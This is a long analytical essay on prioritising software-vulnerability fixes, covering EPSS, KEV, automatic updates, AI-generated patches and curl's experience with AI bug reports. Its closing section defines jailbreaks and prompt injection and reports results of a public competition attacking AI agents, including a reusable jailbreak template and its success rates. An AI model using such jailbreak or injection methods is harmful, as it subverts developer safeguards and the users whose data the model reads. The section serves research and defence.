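Few people defend fixing flaws in the order they arrive, but this method requires no ranking and eventually reaches every flaw. It may appeal to maintainers, who have to check a report before they can rank it. Deployers have less reason to use it, since KEV and EPSS are free and EPSS already ranks nearly every published CVE.

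Patching by severity is easy to audit because anyone can check whether a team met its deadlines. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives typical deadlines of 15 days for critical flaws, 30 for high ones and 90 for medium ones, and notes that rules on card payments and health records still refer to severity. It calls such deadlines harmful because a team ends up spending as much effort on a flaw scored 9.8 that nobody exploits as on one scored 7.5 that is under attack. The US government has come to a similar view. According to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA's June directive means that federal agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS.

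In April 2026, the week it announced Project Glasswing, Anthropic recommended in a guide that security teams patch everything in KEV immediately, then everything above an EPSS threshold of their choice. The aim is to reduce thousands of open CVEs to a manageable list. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* endorses this advice, which is unsurprising because the company runs EPSS. The O'Reilly article also endorses it, but shares whole passages with Empirical Security's blog, so the two endorsements probably come from the same people.

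Anthropic's guide doesn't rely on ranking alone, though. It tells teams to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and to deal with other flaws within days. It also advises them to automate installation and restarts wherever they can accept the risk of an outage. Manual approval takes time, and the guide calls delay "the primary risk" now that AI models can quickly turn a patch into an exploit.

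For organisations with no security team, the guide leaves out ranking and calls automatic updates the single most effective step they can take. Anthropic's overall advice is therefore to update automatically where possible and to rank the work that people still have to do by hand.

### Choosing 600 flaws out of 10,000

Suppose a team has 10,000 open flaws, attackers will exploit 400 of them this month, and the team can fix 600. These proportions are close to those in the developers' test of EPSS version 4, where 47% of the flaws that EPSS selected came under attack. At that rate, 600 fixes chosen with EPSS would include 282 of the 400 flaws that attackers will exploit.

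If a flaw's age is unrelated to its chance of attack, a team that fixes 600 flaws in arrival order would fix only 24 that get attacked. To fix 282 attacked flaws that way, it would have to fix 7,050 flaws in total, about 12 times its capacity.

Fixing the most severe flaws first does better than fixing them in the order they arrive, but not by much. If the team fixed flaws rated 7 or higher on the CVSS scale in no particular order, it would catch about 35. If it started at the top of the scale and chose randomly among ties, it would probably catch about 77, based on attack data for early 2026.

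Fixing KEV flaws first would hardly change the EPSS total. If the team's flaws resemble the whole CVE list, about 60 of the 10,000 are in KEV, and fixing them would use a tenth of the team's capacity. In December 2022 sensors saw activity against about half of the KEV flaws, so they are roughly as likely to be targeted as the average flaw that EPSS selects. The reason to fix them first is that CISA has evidence that they have been exploited.

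All these figures assume that the team fixes each flaw before attackers get to it. If fixes and attacks both fall at random times during the month, about half the fixes come too late under any policy. EPSS would then stop about 141 and arrival order 12, the same ratio as before.

The independent test by Martinuz and Ceravolo shows a smaller advantage. It used each score to select 5% of new flaws, which would take up 500 of the team's 600 fixes. The table applies the share each score caught to the 400 exploited flaws.

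| Caught with 500 fixes | Flaws published in 2025 | Flaws published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EPSS | 160 | 109 |
| CVSS, highest first | 50 | 145 |
| No order | 20 | 20 |

In the 2025 results, a team without a ranking would need eight times as many fixes (4,000) to match a team using EPSS. The 2026 column is based on only 11 exploited flaws, but both scores did much better than chance.

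EPSS kept its lead in the 2025 group even when the team could patch only 1% of the flaws, catching eight of the 40 that reached KEV. CVSS could have caught from three to nine, depending on which of the flaws tied at 9.8 the team picked. Choosing among the tied flaws at random would have caught 3.2 on average, and catching nine would have been extremely unlikely.

The independent test makes ranking look less valuable in absolute terms. Only about one in a thousand of the new flaws in the 2025 group reached KEV in the following six months. A team with 10,000 such flaws could expect about ten to reach KEV, and its 500 EPSS fixes would cover four of them. Whether 500 fixes are worth it depends on how much damage those four could do and how long each fix takes.

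### If AI finds ten times as many flaws

AI could raise the number of open flaws from 10,000 to 100,000 while the team can still fix only 600. The result depends mostly on how many of the new flaws attackers exploit.

| Open flaws | Exploited this month | Stopped in arrival order | Stopped by EPSS | Stopped by a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 24 | 282 | 400 |
| 100,000 | 400 | about 2 | 47 to 282 | 400 |
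| 100,000 | 4,000 | 24 | 282 or more | 600 |

If attackers still exploit only 400 flaws, the EPSS result depends on how the new flaws score. If they all score low, the top 600 stay the same and the team still catches 282. If they score like the old unexploited flaws, the threshold that used to select 600 would now select about 3,600. Picking 600 of those at random would catch about 47 exploited flaws, and starting with the highest scores would catch more. FIRST's forecasters reported that the number of high EPSS scores had stayed fairly flat, so the new flaws don't yet seem to be getting many high scores. Even if the team caught only 47, that would be about 20 times as many as it would catch by working in arrival order, compared with 12 times before.

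If the number of exploited flaws also rises tenfold, even a team with a perfect ranking can fix only 600 of the 4,000, or 15%, leaving 3,400 open. With EPSS, at 47% efficiency, it would fix 7%, which is still 12 times as many as it would by fixing flaws in arrival order. To get back to fixing 70% of exploited flaws with EPSS, the team would have to fix about 6,000 flaws a month. This is a good reason to follow Stucke's recommendation that teams check how overloaded they are before they adopt more complex ways to rank flaws.

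The evidence so far falls between the two cases. While disclosures roughly doubled, the number of exploited flaws rose by about a tenth in VulnCheck's count and about two thirds in Google's.

### Where installing everything wins

These examples count each flaw as one job, but one update may close many, as Mozilla's Firefox 150 did with 271. Suppose 500 updates cover the 10,000 flaws, each closing 20. If the 600 flaws with the highest EPSS scores are spread at random among the updates, about 355 updates contain at least one. Installing only those updates saves 29% of the work, not the 94% we would get by counting flaws. A team that can install 500 updates a month needs ranking only to decide which to install first.

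The order of updates can still make a difference. *KEVGraph* (2026) compared plans for updating a set of packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. A plan that followed EPSS reached a known exploited flaw in its first step, while one that followed CVSS reached none until step 18. The set had 186 flaws rated above 8 that weren't in KEV, so a severity ranking could put many other flaws first. But the set had only five KEV flaws, and EPSS uses KEV listings as an input, which gave EPSS an advantage. The 17-step delay matters if a person has to test and approve each update, but hardly matters if a machine runs the whole plan in an afternoon.

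Automatic updating is also better when attacks come before scores can rise. Prompt updates would have stopped attacks on some of the 92 flaws in the 2025 group that CISA listed within 30 days, though not attacks that began before a patch existed.

Anthropic's 24-hour rule is a compromise between ranking and updating everything, since it applies only when an exploit exists. Only 2.6% of CVEs in Tenable's sample had public demonstration code, and at that rate the rule shouldn't create much work. But if AI lets attackers write an exploit for almost any patch, the rule would require updating every exposed system within a day of almost every patch, which only a team with automated updates could do.

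Some systems can't update themselves, however. Regulators may have certified a medical device in one exact configuration, for example, and a hospital can't let it restart during an operation. Teams that maintain such systems still have to choose which flaws to fix first.

### Patches that break things

The strongest argument against updating everything at once is that patches sometimes fail. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, put the choice into a formula. They advised installing a patch as soon as

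p_fail × cost of a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ p_breach × cost of a break-in

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch is faulty and p_breach is the chance of a break-in if the team leaves the flaw open. Over time, p_fail falls because other users discover the faulty patches, while p_breach rises as more attackers learn about the flaw. If installing costs nothing and a break-in costs C times as much as a bad patch, the condition becomes p_fail ≤ C × p_breach.

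To estimate the chance that a patch is faulty, researchers examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had a patch. Vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the problems were discovered within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. The cumulative number of problems discovered levelled off at about 10 days and again at about 30, so the researchers suggested patching at one of those two points.

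Adam Shostack wrote in a mailing-list post that about one patch in six was faulty, and that administrators remember the bad patches and forget the ones that worked (Shostack, in *Microsoft and Security*). He also said that he and his colleagues hadn't examined how serious the problems were, so the 18% includes patches that were merely incomplete as well as any that crashed systems.

The 10- and 30-day figures come only from the record of faulty patches. Beattie and colleagues had no good data on p_breach and told administrators to estimate it for their own systems. They admitted in a footnote that their advice would work less well if everyone followed it, because people who wait depend on others to find the faulty patches.

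Another weakness of their formula is that it compares the total risk on each side. A team deciding whether to wait needs to know how much the wait itself would lower the risk of a bad patch and raise the risk of a break-in. On their figures, waiting 17.5 days avoids 10 of the 112 patches, which cuts the risk of installing a bad one by 9 percentage points. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as a bad patch, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those days is under 0.9%.

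EPSS can help estimate that chance. Suppose that when attackers use a flaw, they reach one organisation in ten and always get in, which is a pessimistic assumption for most flaws. A typical flaw in the earlier example has a 4% chance of attack in a month, so waiting 17.5 days carries a risk of about 0.2%, and the team should wait. A flaw with an EPSS score of 47% carries a risk of 2.7% over the same period, and the team should install the patch at once. Waiting and patching at once are equally good at a score of about 15%.

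That threshold would fall to about 6 or 7% if patches needed follow-up fixes only as often as Beale found in the Linux kernel (0.076 per fix) and half of the problems still appeared within 17.5 days. It would fall to 1.5% if a break-in cost a hundred times as much as a bad patch. These rough figures suggest that even a team that plans to install every patch can use EPSS to decide which ones to let other people try first.

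Later economists treated the same choice as a trade-off between confidentiality, which break-ins harm, and availability, which outages harm. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams used such a model to work out when large organisations should patch their users' computers and their networks.

A faulty automatic update can also damage many machines at once. In July 2024, an automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Deployers can reduce this risk by testing an update on a few machines before installing it on the rest. Anthropic recommends regression testing, which checks that whatever worked before an update still works after it.

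Big releases make testing more important. At the rate Beale found for kernel fixes of one or two lines, a release with 271 fixes would need about six follow-up fixes. Most would probably be minor, but the deployer can't install only the good fixes. Empirical Security similarly worries that AI agents patching quickly without good priorities would break things and waste money on flaws that were never dangerous. The company sells prioritization, but its point holds wherever each change carries some risk.

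### Exposure on the deployer's own network

EPSS gives a flaw the same score for every organisation, even when the risks are very different. The O'Reilly article describes two hypothetical organisations with the same CVE. At one, the vulnerable code faces the internet, behind a firewall that doesn't inspect the relevant traffic. At the other, the flaw is on an internal system that accepts input from a single account.

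Differences in exposure can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose attackers who use a flaw reach one in ten exposed machines but only one in a thousand internal ones. A flaw with an EPSS score of 10% on an exposed machine then carries a 1% risk, while a flaw with a score of 50% on an internal machine carries a 0.05% risk. A team that followed EPSS alone would fix the flaw on the internal machine first.

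Knowing which machines are exposed can also save a lot of work. If a fifth of the 10,000 flaws are on exposed machines, attackers will exploit about 80 of those 2,000 this month. The team's 600 EPSS fixes would catch 56 of the 80, but 480 of the fixes would go to internal machines. If the team fixed only flaws on exposed machines, it could catch the same 56 with 120 fixes, assuming EPSS works equally well on both groups. It could use the other 480 fixes for more of the exposed flaws or for the internal ones that would matter most if an attacker got inside.

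Ranking by exposure requires an accurate list of machines. Anthropic's guide recommends keeping an inventory of everything that faces the internet, and notes that a team can look up its own addresses in public scanning indexes to see what an attacker would see. It also suggests that an AI model with knowledge of the team's systems could estimate how exposed each flaw is. That could greatly reduce the work of gathering local context, though a wrong estimate could push an urgent flaw down the queue.

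Many people who work in security agree that triage needs local information. Mascellino quotes Sunil Gottumukkala, whose company sells software for fixing flaws, as saying that a KEV listing is half the job and "the other half is whether it matters in your environment." Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, an AI security firm, advises combining KEV, EPSS and local context. He also asks who will make sure that federal agencies assess their risks properly, given the cuts to CISA's staff and budget.

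Empirical Security proposes a "local model", which it trains on one organisation's machines, defences and history of attacks. The company admits it may be biased, and neither of its two posts gives test results for these models. Most organisations also see few successful attacks, so a model of one network has little data to learn from. A simple rule that puts exposed machines first may give much of the same benefit.

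Ranking by exploit probability ignores local exposure, but so do CVSS base scores and arrival order, so this is not a reason to return to them. It is a better reason to use automatic updates, which protect a forgotten server without anyone having to rank it, as long as they are turned on.

### Are flaws too dense for fixing to help?

In 2014 the security expert Dan Geer asked whether fixing flaws makes software safer at all. In *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014), a mailing-list post that quotes his speech that year at the Black Hat security conference, he credits the question to an article by Bruce Schneier. Fixing one flaw clearly improves a program that has six (flaws are "sparse") but makes no detectable difference to one that has six thousand (flaws are "dense").

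Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for fixing to work. He proposed that the US government buy every flaw on the market for ten times any other bid and publish them all, which would make everyone else's secret stockpiles worthless. He added that machine-written code might change his analysis. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) still leaves open whether flaws are scarce enough, and suggests that AI tools might settle the question by removing whole classes of flaws.

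Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* claims that software flaws are now known to be dense, which makes patching without priorities an endless task. It cites Jonathan Spring, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, who linked the search for flaws to the proof that no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). It also cites the thousands of new flaws that AI models have found in heavily checked software.

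Neither reason settles the question. The halting problem means that no general method can certify every program as free of flaws, but it implies nothing about how many flaws a given program has. In May 2026 Anthropic had 23,019 suspected flaws found by AI in more than a thousand projects, an average of at most about 23 each, which is much closer to six than to six thousand. Later models may find more.

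One way to estimate how many flaws a program has is to compare two searches, a method biologists use to count animals. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* explains it with frogs. If you catch, mark and release 41 frogs, then later catch 62, six of them marked, the pond holds about 41 × 62 ÷ 6 = 424 frogs. Similarly, if two teams searching a program found 41 and 62 flaws, with six in common, they would have found 97 different flaws and missed about 327.

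The method assumes that searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find. Real searches tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Two AI models with similar training would probably have this problem too.

For a deployer, the number of undiscovered flaws matters less than the number that attackers use. Attackers concentrate on a small share of known flaws, so removing 282 of the 400 in the example is a big reduction even if thousands of others stay open. But an attacker needs only one way in. If each exploited flaw left open has a chance q of letting somebody into the network this month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in through n of them is

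1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Exploited flaws left open | Break-in chance if q is 0.1% | Break-in chance if q is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (nothing fixed) | 33% | 98% |
| 376 (arrival order) | 31% | 98% |
| 118 (EPSS) | 11% | 69% |
| 4,000 (ten times as many, nothing fixed) | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 3,400 (ten times as many, perfect ranking) | 97% | nearly 100% |

With 400 exploited flaws and a small q, ranking by EPSS cuts the risk by two thirds, while fixing flaws in the order they arrive barely changes it. With 4,000, the attackers' options are dense in Geer's sense, and even a perfect ranking that fixes 600 of them lowers the risk by only one percentage point. To get the risk back to 33%, the team would have to fix 3,600 exploited flaws in a month, six times its capacity.

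## What helps when ranking is not enough?

Ranking changes which flaws a team fixes first, but not how many it can fix. An overloaded team can also raise its capacity, cut the number of reports it receives, or make the flaws it leaves open less dangerous.

### AI-written patches

The obvious way to fix more flaws is to have AI write the fixes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for programs that find and patch flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' programs found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), in an average of 45 minutes. At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%.

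DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers more than patching. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could also be a proof that a flaw existed or an assessment of a bug report. The teams spent a total of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That overstates the cost of a patch, because it includes the cost of searching for flaws and several teams may have patched the same one. Neither figure includes the time a maintainer would need to check the result.

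The programs also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote 11 patches for real flaws, all for Java code. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Companies that run power, water and hospital systems have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. These companies may most need the tools' ability to test patches automatically, because they often struggle to test patches on their customised equipment.

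In February 2026, the contest's winners, Team Atlanta, repeated the patching part with newer AI. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), they gave ten combinations of coding agent and model the 63 planted flaws, each with an input that crashed the program. An agent had three tries to write a patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. The researchers then read all 630 patches by hand. The best combination fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for an agent using a 2025 model.

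About one in five of the best agent's patches passed every automatic check and were still wrong. The most common mistake was to change what the program normally does. Other patches hid the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when the real error was a miscalculated length. Having another AI choose between three agents' patches helped a little. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between agents are not reliable.

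Results were much worse on harder flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six complex, high-impact flaws. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else by mistake. Few patches succeeded, and the paper concluded that highly automated patching was more likely to do damage than to fix the flaw. The six flaws were chosen for their difficulty, so the results can't show how well AI patches ordinary ones, and better models have come out since. But maintainers would most like help with difficult flaws like these.

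Wrong patches create extra work. Suppose AI halves the human time per fix, but reviewers miss every wrong patch, and each fix leads to an average of 0.2 follow-up fixes instead of the Linux kernel's 0.09. Human work per flaw then falls by 43% instead of 50%, which is still a large gain. The bigger danger is that the team marks a flaw as fixed and stops watching it while attackers can still exploit it.

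### What maintainers accept

Three programmes show how many AI-found flaws maintainers go on to fix.

| Programme | Reports sent | Known to be fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source reports, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, to 15 November 2026 | 99 | 55 | 56% |

Patch the Planet is run by Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in DARPA's contest. Its staff aim to send patches with their reports, and projects had accepted 37 by the launch, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The firm's running tally lists 2,036 reported bugs, of which 1,357 are confirmed. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 and have yet to decide on another 213 fixes. About half of the confirmed bugs therefore have no fix on offer, even though the project was set up to supply them.

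The pilot by GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, involved the most checking. The companies cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, each with a suggested repair (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). Seven researchers checked the findings by hand and spent about two days on each project, according to a Taiwanese news report (商傳媒, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*, 2026). That is about an hour per report if one person checked each project, and most of a working day if all seven did.

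The 56% isn't strictly comparable with the other shares, because it comes from a few projects that all had funding from a GitHub security programme. Only 14 of the 55 fixes were in a released version by 15 November. The pattern still makes sense, because anything the sender does beforehand saves time for the few people who know the code. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that just reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 to 60 minutes.

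Google is trying the same approach on a larger scale. OSS-Fuzz, its free service that tests open-source programs with unexpected inputs, now attaches patches written by an AI agent called CodeMender. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, admit that many projects have received AI patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Google therefore tests each patch, sends none to projects that restrict AI code, and has its own engineers review every patch during the trial period. That review is temporary, but judging by Team Atlanta's results, automatic tests can't replace it.

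### How curl tried to cut its workload

A security official estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular open-source project received two or three bug reports a week before AI. By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once. The file-transfer program curl has tried more ways of coping than most projects, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about each of them.

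One measure was to stop paying for reports. In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid a reward for each confirmed flaw. After six years, Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports, of which 78 (15%) were real security flaws. Another 11 were "AI slop", flaws that AI had invented, and many more followed. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 because it gave people too strong a reason to "make up" problems.

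The invented reports had practically disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports doubled again, and about 15 to 16% were real flaws, according to a summary of a post by Stenberg on daily.dev. Ending the bounty may have put off people hoping for easy money, although AI models also became better at finding real flaws around the same time. By late October, curl was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at two hours each, assessing them would take 20 hours a day.

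Maintainers can also ask for a reproduction, a small program that triggers the flaw, with every report. Stenberg recommends this because maintainers otherwise have to write one themselves. The request used to keep out people who hadn't really found anything, but he says on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that making a reproduction now takes "a prompt or two". So asking for one saves maintainers time on each report but probably doesn't reduce the number of reports much.

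AI-made reproductions aren't always good either. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reports, found that maintainers rejected 24% of the reproductions labelled as AI-generated (8 of 34) and 5% of the others. The labelled sample is small, and people who disclose using AI may not be typical of all who use it.

In July 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports while its maintainers rested and caught up on other work. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from it. A pause doesn't remove flaws, and reports held until August still need answers. In September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and released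 a fix on 14 October, two weeks ahead of schedule. If she had found the flaw in July, curl would have asked her to wait until August to report it.

Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that more than 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity. Public handling doesn't reduce the work per report, but it lets outsiders help. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before the fix is released, which Stenberg accepts as unavoidable.

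*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first big test, an email from Anthropic on 5 November with 45 findings. The curl team agreed that five were security flaws, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as wrong because its proposed patch would have created the flaw it warned about. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open. Although 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem, Anthropic's tool was far too quick to call a bug a vulnerability. The share confirmed as security flaws was low partly because curl has raised its bar for what counts as one. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

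### Should finders hold reports back?

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, and it did, to some extent. Slower reporting keeps more of the backlog with the finder instead of the maintainer. This needn't delay any fix, as long as the maintainer has enough reports to work on. The finder can also use the wait to remove duplicates and write patches. But maintainers can't warn users about flaws they haven't heard of, and they have to trust the finder to send the worst ones first.

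The main argument against holding findings back is that attackers may find the same flaws. Stenberg thinks somebody else would probably have found Anthropic's 45 findings if curl hadn't asked for them. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes how Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University used older GPT models to try to find more than the 479 flaws that Claude Mythos had reportedly found in the Linux kernel. They found about 300 at first, about 600 with better workflows, and about 1,000 after training the models on known flaws. The team then found flaws faster than it could report them.

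These totals don't show how many of the flaws were the same. If the kernel has 10,000 flaws that such tools can find, and attackers find 1,000 of them at random, a flaw that a lab holds back has a 10% chance of being among them. If it has only 2,000, the chance is 50%. Duplicate reports are a good sign of how much searches overlap. Stenberg lists them among curl's problems and blames people running the same tools, so the risk that attackers will find a flaw a lab holds back looks substantial, at least for curl.

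Publishing too early is dangerous as well. A 2026 attack on newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, used hundreds of AI agents and broke into a machine in under four hours. A private report to a maintainer gives attackers much less to work with, though secrecy is becoming less effective. Anil Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer whose agents found an undisclosed flaw from a rough hint, argues for faster patches and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

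I think the sensible rule is to report severe flaws at once and minor ones at whatever rate the maintainer asks for. Anthropic's tools tend to overrate severity, so some minor flaws would be reported early, but delaying a severe one would be much worse.

### Removing code and changing languages

Deployers can reduce the number of flaws they have to patch by uninstalling software they don't use. The only estimate of this benefit in the queueing studies is theoretical. In Faghani's model, the number of flaws arriving is proportional to the attack surface (roughly, how much of a system outsiders can reach), so removing a third of the attack surface cuts arrivals by a third.

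Maintainers could similarly drop features that hardly anyone uses. Stenberg says that many new reports describe odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to try. But curl promises not to break the programs that rely on it, so removing an option is difficult.

A memory-safe language prevents whole classes of flaw. In C, the programmer decides when to release memory, and a mistake can leave the program using memory it has already released, which is called a use-after-free. If attackers can put their own data in that memory, they may be able to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java rule out most such mistakes. The flaw that curl fixed early in October was a use-after-free, and Stenberg agrees that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented it.

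He still won't rewrite curl. He argues that a rewrite would be slow and introduce new problems, that the team aren't Rust experts, and that curl runs on many platforms Rust doesn't support. His argument is strong for a program polished over almost thirty years, but it doesn't apply to new code. Memory-safe code also has plenty of flaws to triage. Twelve of the 18 real flaws found in DARPA's final were in Java, and the Ghost flaw was an SQL injection, not a memory flaw.

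### Dividing effort between finding and fixing

A team with a fixed number of people also has to decide how many should look for flaws and how many should fix them. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, worked out the best split for a simple model. Developers create λ flaws a month. The defenders find each flaw after a random delay that averages 1/f months, so f measures how fast they search. The flaw then joins a first-come queue for a team that can fix μ a month. Its average lifetime, from creation to fix, is

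1/f + 1/(μ − λ)

If f and μ have to add up to a fixed budget b, the best choice is

f = (b − λ)/2 and μ = (b + λ)/2

The team should put enough effort into fixing to match arrivals, then split the rest equally between finding and fixing. With λ at 0.3 and b at 0.7, 0.4 is left over, so finding and fixing each get 0.2 of it, and a flaw lasts ten months on average. Splitting the 0.4 into 0.3 and 0.1, either way round, would raise the average to 13.3 months.

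Cosandal and colleagues also prove that an equal split gives a flaw the lowest chance of surviving beyond any age. The equal split therefore minimises the expected number of attacks, no matter how attackers' interest in a flaw grows or fades, as long as that interest doesn't depend on how long the defenders will take.

The result has assumptions that matter here:

- The team can fix flaws faster than developers create them. An overloaded team has nothing left over to divide.
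- The queue is first-come, so urgent flaws don't go first.
- One unit of effort buys the same increase in f as in μ.
- Flaws arrive at a steady rate, with no large stock of old ones.

AI has upset the last two. If a unit of effort produces nine times as much finding as fixing, a flaw's average lifetime is shortest when the team puts only a quarter of its spare effort into finding. While AI is still uncovering old flaws faster than anyone can fix them, more searching mainly lengthens the queue. That is a reason to move people from finding to fixing, though the proof doesn't cover this case.

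Cosandal and colleagues also show that better AI on both sides can leave defenders worse off. In their example, each flaw attracts 34 attacks on average. When AI doubles the speed of finding, fixing and recruiting attackers, the average becomes infinite, because the number of attackers now grows faster than defenders find flaws. This happens partly because the example assumes that attackers attract others twice as fast but lose interest no sooner. The example also divides the defenders' effort badly. If they split the doubled budget by the paper's own rule, the same formula gives about 3.8 attacks per flaw, compared with the original 34.

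### Limiting the harm of unfixed flaws

Some defences work even if nobody fixes the flaw. Segmentation divides a network into parts, so an attacker who breaks into one machine can't easily reach the rest. Deployers can also filter traffic or use a temporary rule that blocks a particular attack, like the one Ghost offered its users. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, a second login factor and thorough logs, because they don't depend on one patch arriving in time.

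Faghani compared segmentation with faster fixing in a simulation of 260 connected systems, in which a few hubs had most of the connections. In the simulation, AI had made finding flaws eight times faster. Faster fixing doubled the number of flaws each system could fix, and segmentation weakened every connection by 60%. Risk was the share of systems that attackers compromised, with important systems counting for more.

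| Defence | Average backlog per system | Risk | Time until 20% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled fixing capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 | 2.4 steps |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 1.8 steps |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 2.4 steps |

In the paper's table, doubling capacity left much less risk than segmentation did in a network dominated by hubs, and adding segmentation to doubled capacity cut risk by only another 5%. This contradicts the abstract, which states that segmentation can reduce the spread of attacks in such networks more than faster fixing alone. Another measure, apparently the size of the largest connected group of compromised systems, was 0.838 with no defence, 0.790 with segmentation and 0.587 with doubled capacity.

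The model's formulas suggest why. Attacks spread more easily to systems with more open flaws, and at these backlogs doubling the capacity to fix flaws weakens that spread by about 57%. This is nearly as much as the 60% from segmentation, and faster fixing also prevents some of the original break-ins.

I wouldn't conclude from this that segmentation is a poor choice. All the inputs are invented, and the simulation doesn't compare what the two defences cost. A company might be able to divide its network in a year but have no way to double its fixing capacity. The simulated attacks are also extreme, since attackers hold a fifth of the network within the first three of 70 steps under every defence.

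The earlier break-in figures are a better argument for defences of this kind. With 4,000 exploited flaws, each with a 0.1% chance of letting somebody in during the month, a team that used a perfect ranking to fix 600 of them still faced a 97% chance of a break-in. If filtering and segmentation halved the chance for each remaining flaw, the overall chance would still be 82%. If they cut the chance for each flaw to a tenth, the overall chance would be 29%, the same as if the team had fixed 3,660 flaws without them.

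A tenfold reduction is hard to achieve. A blocking rule usually covers only one flaw, and Ghost warned that its own rule might also block legitimate requests. A second login factor wouldn't have helped Ghost's users, because the attackers stole a key that gave them control without logging in. The calculation also treats the flaws as independent, but if one attack gets past a filter, similar ones probably will too.

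## How do flaws found by red-teaming an AI model differ from software vulnerabilities?

AI labs also have backlogs of flaws. Their staff and outside testers red-team models before and after release, deliberately attacking or probing them to find flaws before others do. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw in an AI system as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows somebody or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The policy may be unwritten, and a flaw can exist without an attacker.

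A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful requests in a field. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data the model reads for its user, such as an email or web page, and it usually harms the user. A model can also do harm without an attacker, for example by telling a patient the wrong dose in answer to an honest question.

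A prompt injection resembles the SQL injection in Ghost. Programmers usually repair an SQL injection by separating the visitor's text from the command. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so there is no faulty line to correct.

Some flaws in AI models cause harm in ordinary use, without an attacker, so exploit prediction doesn't help triage them. A mistake that occurs in one conversation in a million would happen 100 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. A software flaw that no attacker wants to exploit can wait for the next upgrade, but this kind of flaw keeps causing harm until it is fixed.

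### Counting successes and counting flaws

In March and April 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition to attack AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a payment system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios, and that more than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded.

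The 62,000 successful attacks overstate the number of separate flaws any lab has to fix. Every model failed in every scenario, but there were at most 968 combinations of model and scenario, so each combination accounted for about 64 successful attacks on average. Many attacks were near copies of each other. One template, in which participants only had to change the harmful request, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

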